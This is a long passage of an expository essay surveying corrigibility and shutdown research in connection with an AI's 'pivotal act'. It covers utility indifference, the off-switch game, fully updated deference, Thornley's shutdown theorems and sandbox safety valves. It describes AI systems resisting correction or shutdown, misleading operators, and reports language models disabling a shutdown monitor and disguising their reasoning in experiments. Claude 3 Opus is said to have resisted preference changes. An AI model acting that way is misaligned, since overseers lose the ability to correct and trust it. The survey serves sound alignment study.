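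The gatekeeper also wouldn't stop people from causing great suffering or even going extinct, as long as they did it without building a superintelligence. If its makers' original intervention had left other damage behind, the gatekeeper would keep running without repairing it. Keeping an AI running helps with hidden faults only if its job includes repairing them, and the narrow goal that makes the gatekeeper easier to specify doesn't include repairs.

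### An AI that keeps its word

The honorable AI plan starts with an AI that is about as intelligent as a very capable person, could quickly become intelligent enough to take over the world, and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Its makers tell it that it lives in a simulated world and offer it a deal. The AI would destroy every attempt to build AGI for 1,000 years while otherwise affecting human life as little as possible, then divide the universe into two roughly equal halves and leave for one of them with its own kind. If it accepts, its makers connect it to the outside world and stop restricting it. If it refuses, it can keep living in its simulated world for some time, until they pause the simulation for safety.

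The plan's author doesn't recommend rushing to build such an AI and would much prefer people to ban AGI themselves. The author has no version of the plan that anyone could finish before a less careful group built an AGI, and suggests it mainly as evidence that people could solve alignment if they had centuries to work on it.

Its reasoning resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranded traveler in the desert and will take him to town only if he promises to pay on arrival. Once they reach town, a purely selfish traveler has no reason to pay. If the driver can tell who is lying, only a traveler who really would pay gets the ride, so being that sort of person is an advantage.

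The AI would reason in a similar way. It never lies, and it prefers half the universe to being paused, so it would like to be able to say yes truthfully. If it can bind itself to a future course of action, it does so, says yes, and keeps its word. Its makers don't have to give it human values or persuade it to let them change its goals.

The AI leaves after 1,000 years, and people can again build an AGI that kills them. The plan therefore works permanently only if they have used the time to solve the problem or find another safeguard. For the AI, which thinks much faster than people do, the wait might last millions of years.

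### Whether honor is easier than corrigibility

The plan's author claims that honor is a far more natural property for a mind to have than corrigibility. Some people would keep a promise like this even to strange aliens, and the author believes it would be possible to pick one of them out. A rough estimate follows. Suppose one planet in a hundred with human-level creatures produces a species about as trustworthy as ours, and suppose one member in a hundred million is honorable enough for the plan. The chance that a random human-level creature qualifies is then

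10⁻² × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰.

This chance is tiny, but the author thinks the chance of finding a creature corrigible to whoever is simulating its world is much smaller. That seems plausible. An evolved creature might well learn to keep promises by living among others who remember broken ones, but it is hard to think of anything that would teach it to let strangers rewrite its goals.

The estimate is less informative about the AIs that people are likely to build, because it describes creatures that evolved. The author concedes that the chance could be far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for an AI trained by practicing mathematics and engineering, and considers this a plausible way for the first AGI to appear. How often a property arises by itself is also a poor guide to how hard it is to build. Engineers find wheels easy, for example, though evolution has never produced a wheeled animal. Corrigibility might be very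 rare in nature, but designers could still learn to produce it.

An honorable mind is also hard to identify, because a dishonorable one would accept the same offer. Suppose the makers examine 10¹² candidates, of which 100 are honorable, with a test that always passes those 100. If the test wrongly passes one dishonorable candidate in a billion, about 1,000 dishonorable candidates also pass, and a candidate that passes has only a 9% chance of being honorable. Raising that chance to 91% would require an error rate of one in 100 billion. The makers might also check the candidates' records and what they had written about keeping promises, but any dishonorable candidate that realized why would have a reason to pretend.

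Someone who discussed the plan with its author raised the related problem that a mind might be honest only with those who can detect its lies, which would serve it better than being honest with everyone. People can't yet read an AI's mind nearly as well as Parfit's driver can read the traveler's face. The author replied that a mind would want a reputation for honoring agreements with people who couldn't read it, since otherwise they would never offer it any. The author added that falsely claiming to be honest makes it harder to think and plan with others. This gives the AI a reason to care about its reputation while it still needs other people's cooperation, but the reason is much weaker once the AI can take the whole universe without asking.

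The offer itself could weaken the promise. An AI that will be paused if it refuses may feel it is bargaining under duress, and some otherwise honorable minds think it acceptable to lie to someone who threatens them. Others refuse unfair deals on principle, to avoid encouraging more of them. The author answers that half the universe is a fair exchange and that other people's reckless AI projects are the main threat to the AI's world. But in the main version of the plan, the makers present the offer to a copy of the AI and delete the copy if it says no, which makes the deal look less fair.

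Even a completely honest AI can break its promise without deciding to, either by misinterpreting the promise or by losing its character as it makes itself far more capable. The author expects any precise wording to be stupid and any vague wording to leave room for mistakes, and thinks that "as little as possible" will take an extraordinary amount of interpretation. The author also suspects that most people given the same opportunity to enhance themselves would change so badly that they might come to see their own families roughly as they once saw ants.

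Corrigibility matters most in these cases, because operators could tell a corrigible AI that it had misunderstood and stop it, while the makers of an honorable AI can only hope that it agrees with them. So even if honor is easier to obtain, the plan needs a more reliable form of it, because one failure is enough to lose everything.

If people could make an AI that keeps its promises, they could instead ask it to promise to report what it was doing, accept corrections and shut down when told to, in return for the same payment later. The AI might want a larger payment for this, and it would have to trust people to pay after they had switched it off. But its makers could then use its honor to get corrigibility, and they wouldn't have to give up control for 1,000 years to benefit from that honor.

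## What corrigibility must provide if the AI stays

People couldn't correct the AI Nanny, the gatekeeper or the honorable AI once it was running. A group that wants to keep its AI under oversight after a pivotal act needs one that accepts corrections and will still accept them after years of work its operators may barely understand.

### Why an AI resists correction

Suppose an AI melts the world's GPUs and stays to keep the number of working GPUs at zero. A year later, its operators decide that hospitals should have some, and they try to change its goal. The AI judges the change by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, just as an AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to resist being switched to staples.

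*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, points out that understanding its makers perfectly doesn't make an AI corrigible. An AI that knows its programmers meant to give it another goal still judges outcomes by the goal it has. It may even have reason to act as if it had the intended goal until it is too powerful to correct.

Soares and colleagues want an AI that has no incentive to look for ways to mislead its programmers. Penalizing the AI for deceiving people or blocking its off-switch wouldn't remove that incentive. The AI would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would search for a way to do it that the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

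Their informal definition of corrigibility requires more than cooperation and honesty. If a safety measure breaks, a corrigible AI tends to repair it or at least tells its programmers. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other AIs, and those AIs must be corrigible too.

To make the problem precise, they reduced correction to its crudest form, a button that shuts the AI down. They then looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

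- The AI shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to keep people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
- It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They didn't know of any utility function that meets all five.

### Paying the AI not to care

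Let U_N be the AI's normal goal and U_S a goal that it achieves by shutting down. The simplest design switches from U_N to U_S when somebody presses a shutdown button. This fails because the AI can compare the utility it expects from each outcome. If it expects 80 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, it will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 100, it will try to cause a shutdown, and an AI that can't reach the button might do something alarming to make its programmers press it.

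*Utility indifference*, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes the difference. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the AI takes an action a, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its score is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where the correcting term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

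The first part of f adds the value the AI would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. With the numbers above, f is 80 − 10 = 70, so the AI expects 10 + 70 = 80 if somebody presses the button, the same as if nobody does. If its work goes well and it comes to expect 95 from carrying on, f rises to 85 and the two outcomes remain equal in value. A fixed f would no longer make them equal once the AI's expectations changed.

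After the shutdown button is pressed, the AI can't change f, so it does best by pursuing U_S and shutting down. Before a press, it won't sacrifice any of its normal utility to make one more or less likely.

Unfortunately, it won't sacrifice anything to keep its subagents under control either. Suppose the AI is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and giving the machines an off-switch would cost it 0.01 units of U_N. These are invented scores for its two options:

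| | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with an off-switch | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Machines without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The AI leaves the off-switch out of its machinery because the term f fully compensates it for the disaster that would follow a shutdown. After a pivotal act, that machinery could be a cloud of nanomachines.

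The second failure is that the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because its expected score always equals what it expects from U_N *given that nobody presses it*. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI expects 10 and builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads any more likely. A more powerful AI that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans go badly, so that people will shut it down in those cases.

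*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) argues that Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* repairs much of this. The AI plans for two worlds, one in which somebody has set the button to "pressed" and one in which somebody has set it to "not pressed", and it ignores its own influence on which world it gets. The arm is now useless, since the coin still lands tails half the time in the world where the button stays unpressed. The AI also has a reason to put off-switches on its machines, because it plans for the world in which it will need them. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed, because it is indifferent to whether they press the button and therefore to whether they know when they should.

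### The off-switch game

A different approach gives the AI a reason to want people's judgement. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues modeled this as the *off-switch game*, in which the AI tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −6 to the person, with equal chances, and switching off is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.) If the AI acts without asking, it expects

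0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.

If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The AI therefore leaves its off-switch alone without needing a special rule. If the person uses the switch, the AI learns that the action was bad, and its goal is to avoid doing anything bad for the person.

Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

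0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−6) = 5 − 8e,

which is better than 2 as long as e is below 37.5%. Most operators could manage that. But the limit depends on how sure the AI already is. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, it should defer only while

e < 6(1 − p) / (10p + 6(1 − p)).

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an error-free person | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
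|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 37.5% |
| 80% | 6.80 | 8.00 | 13.0% |
| 95% | 9.20 | 9.50 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.90 | 0.6% |

Suppose an AI is 95% sure that an action is good, and its operator, who is wrong 10% of the time, tells it to stop. The AI treats the order as evidence against the action, but still thinks there is a 68% chance that the action is good and the operator is mistaken. At that probability the action's expected value is nearly 5, so the AI goes ahead.

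### How deference wears away

An AI defers because people know something it doesn't, and it can learn this by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

With operators who are wrong 10% of the time, the AI in this example stops deferring once it is more than about 84% sure. An AI that carries out its act in a month and is then suspended may never become that sure. One that stays for twenty years will see its operators make thousands of decisions, and each will help it predict the next. If it expects to know better than its operators eventually, it has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it does, so that it can use the knowledge later.

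Losing this deference is dangerous if the AI is confident and wrong about what people want. If it were right, it would do them a favor by ignoring their mistakes. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the danger with an AI whose makers believe it pursues human preferences, when it really aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI has a reason to consult people about the color, because it isn't sure which one they prefer, but it is certain about making paperclips, so nothing they say will change its mind about that.

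*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the programmers make a mistake of this kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI learns what a person wants while helping them. In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where they needed a minus. If they did, the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

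In 5% of cases this makes the person lose 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so even someone who always gives the best possible instructions loses on average. An off-switch that the AI may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty AI calculates that it will gain more by carrying on. If the programmers force it to obey, a careful person can raise the average to 0.9. But if the AI can then find a route that avoids the place where the switch works, it takes that route and the person again loses on average.

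The off-switch game results are correct, but they assume that the AI's beliefs about what people might want contain no errors like this one. People need an off-switch mainly when somebody has made such an error. Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the AI and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

Designers might try to keep the AI permanently uncertain instead, but it has reason to listen to people only if their behavior reveals what is good, and in that case it can learn this from them and become less uncertain. An AI that stays for decades may keep deferring on new questions, such as what people will want from uploaded researchers in the fifteenth year, which nobody can tell it in the first. Its deference would decline soonest on decisions it has seen hundreds of times, such as whether to shut down another chip factory,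 and many of the decisions that need oversight after a pivotal act would be of that sort.

### An off-switch nobody can afford to use

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together keep a person in control of an AI's shutdown:

- *Obedience*: when the person asks the AI to shut down, it does, along with any subagents.
- *Vigilance*: the AI makes sure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the person's information, shutting down would be better than letting it continue. It can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid the request.
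- *Caution*: shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave people below some neutral level of welfare.

An AI that meets all three conditions will provably leave people at or above the neutral level on average. Without the third condition, an obedient AI with a well-informed operator could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An AI that maintains its own intervention can become indispensable without trying to. Suppose it is the only thing preventing rival groups from rebuilding their chips, but it has also begun to confiscate ordinary computers against its operators' wishes. Letting it continue is worth −20, while shutting it down is worth −100 because the rivals would immediately start again. The operators know all the facts and the shutdown button works perfectly, but they would be foolish to press it. They have lost control of the AI even though they are vigilant and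 it would obey a shutdown order.

To satisfy the third condition, the AI would have to work from the start towards a world that could manage without it. It could train human inspectors, give them its records of every chip factory, and build monitoring equipment that people can run themselves. It would also have to keep this up, because people forget how to do work that a machine does for them. Carey and Everitt mention an AI running an electricity network as one that people can't safely just unplug. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that receives a shutdown order halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all its machinery at once may endanger the people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it have to stay active for hours or days.

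This condition may be impossible to meet for some pivotal acts. If Yudkowsky is right that people can't stop rival projects by themselves, no amount of training will let human inspectors replace the AI. Whether the AI meets the condition then depends on what "neutral" means, which the definition leaves open. If the neutral level is the world just before the act, the AI only has to leave people no worse off than they were when the rivals were catching up. If it is a world safe from those rivals, the AI fails the condition for as long as it is needed. The brain-scanning plan is more likely to meet the condition, because the uploaded researchers might learn to do the AI's job.

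Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions require constant supervision. They also consider an AI that works out for itself when people would want it to shut down, much like Christiano's variant of a task AI. That AI needs less supervision, but it can obstruct people who change their minds or who want it to obey them.

The conditions are also difficult to implement because they refer to what is really good for people. To program vigilance and caution exactly, the designers would need a complete description of human values, which corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations. Impact penalties might provide some caution, while debates between AI advisors and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might help the operators stay vigilant.

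### Rewriting the goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and constructs a version of it that accepts updates, where an update can be a new goal or a shutdown. The original goal must not place any value on the AI's keeping that goal. The construction has three steps:

1. The designers give the AI the ability to refuse any update at no cost.
2. For each action, the AI predicts how well the action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. It gets this prediction as its reward, whether it refuses them or not, plus a small bonus for accepting them.
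3. The AI cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no later rewards to protect.

Hudson's example is an agent that has to cross a small board to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the tile. With invented scores and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
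|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does better by refusing to shut down. If the designers simply forbade refusal, the agent would take the detour to disable the tile. Under the transformed goal, the detour still loses the agent a point and no longer gains it anything, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests an update.

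In the gridworld version of this test, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of runs. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, that figure fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92.2% of runs. The transformation made them easier to catch, which is all it is meant to do. This experiment only changed the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on such a goal.

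An AI that stays after a pivotal act would test the construction much harder than one that shuts down. It values every action as if nobody will ever correct it, so it could prefer a plan that goes very badly if people stop it halfway. Hudson accepts that the transformation supplies only the first of Carey and Everitt's conditions, and that informed operators and a harmless shutdown have to come from the original goal. The transformation also gives the AI no reason to leave a safeguard in place if disabling it wouldn't set back the AI's goal at all. To extend the transformation to subagents, the designers need to know which actions would create an incorrigible subagent. They could draw up a rough list for an AI that trains neural networks, but hardly for one that invents its own nanotechnology.

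### Corrigibility as the only goal

Every design so far has combined a useful goal with a willingness to be corrected, and the two conflict. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the useful goal. The AI's overriding objective would be to help designated people guide, correct and control it. It would still carry out orders, such as fetching coffee, because people have little control over an AI that won't do what they ask. But it wouldn't care about the coffee for its own sake, so it would have no reason to resist when they changed their minds.

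Harms illustrates how corrigibility differs from ordinary helpfulness. Alice sends her AI to buy groceries, and some money is left over. The AI knows she is sad and that ice cream cheers her up. An AI that shared her values would buy some, but a corrigible one wouldn't, because she hasn't asked for it. Similarly, a corrigible AI guarding the world against new GPUs wouldn't start confiscating ordinary computers just because it expected its operators to approve.

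When Harms first set out the idea in 2024, he hoped that a mostly corrigible AI would help its developers correct its remaining flaws. He has since become less optimistic. Improving an almost corrigible system any further may require a completely different design. Developers may also remove every fault they can see while many remain undetected, unless they have a good theory of what to look for.

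Harms also found that an AI could do terrible things while scoring well on his formula for people's power over it. The formula subtracted one imagined outcome from another, and the two canceled whenever people's actions matched their real values. This is usually the case, and then nothing the AI did affected its score. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target. In a podcast interview published by Wilbin, he calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and says that slowing AI development would be much wiser and that practically nobody works on corrigibility full time.

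Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that developers can achieve corrigibility with anything like present methods. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their argument from the online material for their 2025 book. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems largely consists of finding ways around obstacles, and an operator's objection is one more obstacle. An AI that can invent a technology nobody has thought of can use the same kind of thinking to get around its operators. They therefore expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably undermine one or the other.

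They also cite their own unsuccessful MIRI workshops on the shutdown button. The mathematicians who attended included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but nobody had a really good idea. They admit that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, so the failure is limited evidence that the problem is hard.

Some of Harms's supporters reply that the conflict disappears if the AI has no goal except corrigibility. Such an AI would have no separate goal to protect, but the developers would still have to instill corrigibility itself and not something that merely resembles it in training. Harms also thinks corrigibility may be anti-natural.

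Readers of the argument raised two other objections. One was that people, animals, companies and language models don't behave like maximizers of a utility function, so the trouble with the button may come from the mathematics and not from intelligence. A defender answered that this is still the best theory of rational agents available. The other objection concerned an experiment in 2024 in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. Soares and Yudkowsky regard this as the behavior they had predicted, but the reader pointed to later research in which other models of similar ability didn't do the same. (A similar argument continues over models that sabotage their own shutdown.)

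The later research weakens the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI will resist. It provides less evidence about an AI that has performed a pivotal act, because none of the models in these experiments could have overpowered the people testing them. Soares and Yudkowsky compare such tests to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behavior shows very little about how he would act with real power.

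### Whether it would volunteer a fault

An AI that obeys every correction is of little use against a fault that no human has noticed. The original definition of corrigibility, by Soares and colleagues, doesn't clearly require the AI to report such a fault. They want it to report broken safety measures, which would cover a jammed off-switch but not a flaw in a brain scan.

Even an AI that meets all of Carey and Everitt's conditions could stay silent about a problem it finds. Suppose letting it run is worth 20 and shutting it down is worth 10, and it then discovers a flaw in the scans that lowers both values by 5. Running is still better, at 15 against 5, so the operator is right to leave the AI on even without knowing about the flaw. Vigilance covers only information that would change the decision about shutdown, so the AI can satisfy it without mentioning the flaw. In the worked comparison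 above, an AI that repairs only what people point out adds little to the share of the damage they could repair alone.

Harms's version is more demanding. His corrigible AI studies itself without being told to, reports its thoughts honestly and points out possible mistakes in its design. It uses spare time to look for ways to give its operators more control. It would presumably tell them about the flaw in the scans and then wait, because it should not repair the minds of fifty researchers without permission. Waiting would delay the repair but give the operators a chance to refuse it.

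However, the AI has to recognize a fault before it can report it. An AI that counts only working GPUs might consider a failing hospital irrelevant. To report it, the AI needs a good idea of what its operators would object to, including things they have never thought to mention.

The operators could test the AI by planting faults and seeing whether it reports them. But an AI that only wanted to look corrigible would report every fault it thought they had planted, so the operators would learn most from checking whether it reported faults they hadn't planted and had found without its help.

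## Designs that make an AI accept or seek shutdown

A group that only wants to be able to switch its AI off after the act needs less than full corrigibility. Several researchers have tried to design an AI's preferences so that it is either neutral about when it shuts down or has shutdown as its only goal.

### Why a useful agent cares about its button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest it is hard to build an agent that is useful and also leaves its shutdown button alone. Soares and colleagues had found a similar difficulty for agents that maximize expected utility, and Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents.

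The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent prefers that the button be pressed, or that it not be pressed, it will try to bring that outcome about. Most of the theorem's conditions are mild. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and prefer a better chance of getting what it likes more. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

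An agent that meets these conditions will therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference about the press. The second theorem shows that this is rare. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers facts over a short or long history before it shuts down. It finds between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and it prefers more facts when histories are the same length. A short history can be paired with a long one in 6 × 6 = 36 ways.

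Suppose the agent is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short history and 2 in a long one. It prefers 4 facts to 3, so it must prefer 4 in a short history to 2 in a long one. So each short history can tie with at most one long history. At most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to interfere with the button.

According to the third theorem, an agent that is at all patient will also make sacrifices to interfere with the shutdown button. As an invented example, suppose the agent would rather find 5 facts today and 6 tomorrow than 6 today and 4 tomorrow, giving up one fact now for two later. Suppose it would also rather find 6 today and 4 tomorrow than find 6 today and then shut down. It must then prefer 5 today and 6 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown, so it would sacrifice a fact today to keep the button unpressed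 tomorrow. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to interfere.

Thornley uses the theorems to identify conditions that a designer might drop. Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but tampering is a complicated idea, and he doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. He chose to work on *completeness*, which requires that whenever the agent has no preference between two outcomes, it values them exactly equally.

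### Preferences only between histories of equal length

People often have no preference between two things even though they don't value them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and plain mint equally, they would have preferred the mint once it had chips.

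Thornley proposes giving an agent this kind of gap between any two histories of different lengths. The agent prefers some short histories to other short ones and some long histories to other long ones, but it never prefers a long history to a short one, or the reverse, however much either is improved. He calls this *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will shut down.

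Take an AI that guards the world against new GPUs and could spend some of its resources on protecting its own off-switch. These are invented scores:

| | Score if it shuts down after 1 year | Score if it shuts down after 10 years | Chance that it runs for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the off-switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Protects the off-switch | 9 | 99 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer protects the switch because its expected score is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 if it does and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 if it leaves the switch alone. A POST agent ignores how protecting the switch changes the probabilities. It compares 9 with 10 and 99 with 100, and it leaves the switch alone because protecting it scores one point lower in both comparisons. This works even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making paperclips.

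An agent that chooses at random between long and short histories need not resist shutdown half the time, because hardly any action fixes how long the agent will run. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, so it compares its actions at each length and takes the one that does better.

The protection depends on resistance lowering the AI's score. If moving to a fortified data center would speed up the AI's work and so raise its score in both columns, the AI would move and become harder to switch off. A POST agent with a goal about the outside world also has the usual reasons to leave a subagent behind, and POST does not limit the damage the agent does before anyone presses the button.

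Thornley and four colleagues tested a way to train this neutrality in small gridworlds. In one of them, a round ends after 4 moves unless the agent steps on a square that delays the end by another 4. The board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent can reach the coin worth 3 only if it delays the end of the round. Training groups the rounds into sets of 64, and the reward for picking up a coin is

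λ^(n − E/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length. E is the number of rounds so far in the set, n is how many of them had the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The team set λ to 0.9. If 8 of the first 10 rounds were long and 2 were short, the reward for another long round is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the reward for a short one by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in either case.

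After 131,072 rounds, agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always delayed the end and took the coin worth 3. Agents trained with the new reward delayed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 otherwise. They needed few extra rounds to learn this, and results were similar on eight other boards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) have since got near-optimal results in gridworlds with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. None of these agents had to recognize a shutdown in a situation unlike its training, which an AI carrying out a pivotal act would have to do.

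Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent give up large rewards. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short round or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent will extend the round and collect 100. A neutral agent will extend it half the time and average 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the long round could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this.

The loss matters less when people want to decide how long the AI runs. A neutral AI won't resist if its operators change their minds halfway through melting the GPUs, and they can keep it switched on as long as they want the work to continue. But it may also do nothing to prevent an accident that would switch it off, so somebody else would have to protect its power supply. And because it has no preference between stopping and continuing, it won't shut itself down after the act, so its operators will have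 to do that.

### Shutdown when it matters most

Thorstad suspects that researchers are accepting these drawbacks to prevent something they haven't shown to be likely. He proposes a narrower *catastrophic shutdown problem*: an agent should shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and shouldn't try to prevent such a request. The agent is allowed to encourage people to shut it down, since Thorstad sees nothing obviously wrong with that if the alternative is a catastrophe.

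Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog likes to eat disgusting things in the street, but drops them when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, partly because it would treat the request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. As an invented example, suppose carrying on is worth 1 to the AI and a catastrophe would reduce that value by 1,000. If the AI thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, it expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from carrying on. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 1 in 100, it expects 1 − 10 = −9 and shuts down. An AI that cares about respecting people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

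Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favors shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that fit the training equally well and favor staying on. If there are nine such alternatives for each one, the chance that the AI prefers to shut down is 10%. Thorstad replies that current models don't learn this way. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

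He makes a good case that these arguments need further premises to show that an advanced AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But a group about to perform a pivotal act needs reason to believe that its AI would comply, and he doesn't claim to provide one. His reply also assumes that the AI treats a request as evidence about something it cares about. In Carey's example of the misplaced minus sign, the faulty AI expects to gain from the risky action no matter what people tell it.

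After a pivotal act, many shutdown requests would be unrelated to existential catastrophe. The operators might want to turn the AI off because it has finished its task, or because it has begun to confiscate ordinary computers. Thorstad's narrower problem doesn't cover those requests.

### An AI that wants to be off

Goldstein and Robinson would give the AI a single final goal, its own shutdown, and make that goal hard to reach. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe, and people offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

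They think shutdown is an easier goal to specify than human flourishing. For example, the AI might aim to bring its use of computing power below some threshold. A shutdown goal also avoids part of the trouble with Mickey's cauldron, because an AI that has switched itself off can't keep checking that it has succeeded. It would have to take any excessive precautions before shutting down.

An older idea is to make an agent seek shutdown by changing the range of its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models death as a state with zero reward. If every reward in life is between 0 and 1, the agent can't do better by dying and will avoid death. If every reward in life is between −1 and 0, it can't do better by living and will seek death.

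Training might still produce a goal other than shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that has come to value the steps towards its goal for their own sake. If the goal is shutdown, such an agent could stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its goal, because losing it would make shutdown less likely, so their design lets people stop the AI but not necessarily correct it.

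In Conitzer's version, which he calls a *shutdown safety valve*, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the off-switch is between them. Any dangerous ability should be enough for the AI to escape the inner sandbox. Developers who worry about manipulation, for instance, could let the AI out if it solves puzzles about human psychology, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person. People can also promise to switch the AI off once it has done a reasonable job at some other task, and an AI too weak to reach the switch does best by accepting the deal.

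Conitzer sketches a proof that this would keep anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI. He assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things are true:

- The AI can get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers try an AI of about this level before they try anything stronger.
- The AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger ones.

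He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Even if they all held, the design would be a poor fit for a pivotal act. An AI that can melt every GPU on Earth is dangerous, so a working safety valve would switch it off before it carried out the order. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that shuts down as soon as it can "suicidal". Such an agent would be no use to a group that needs it to complete the act first.

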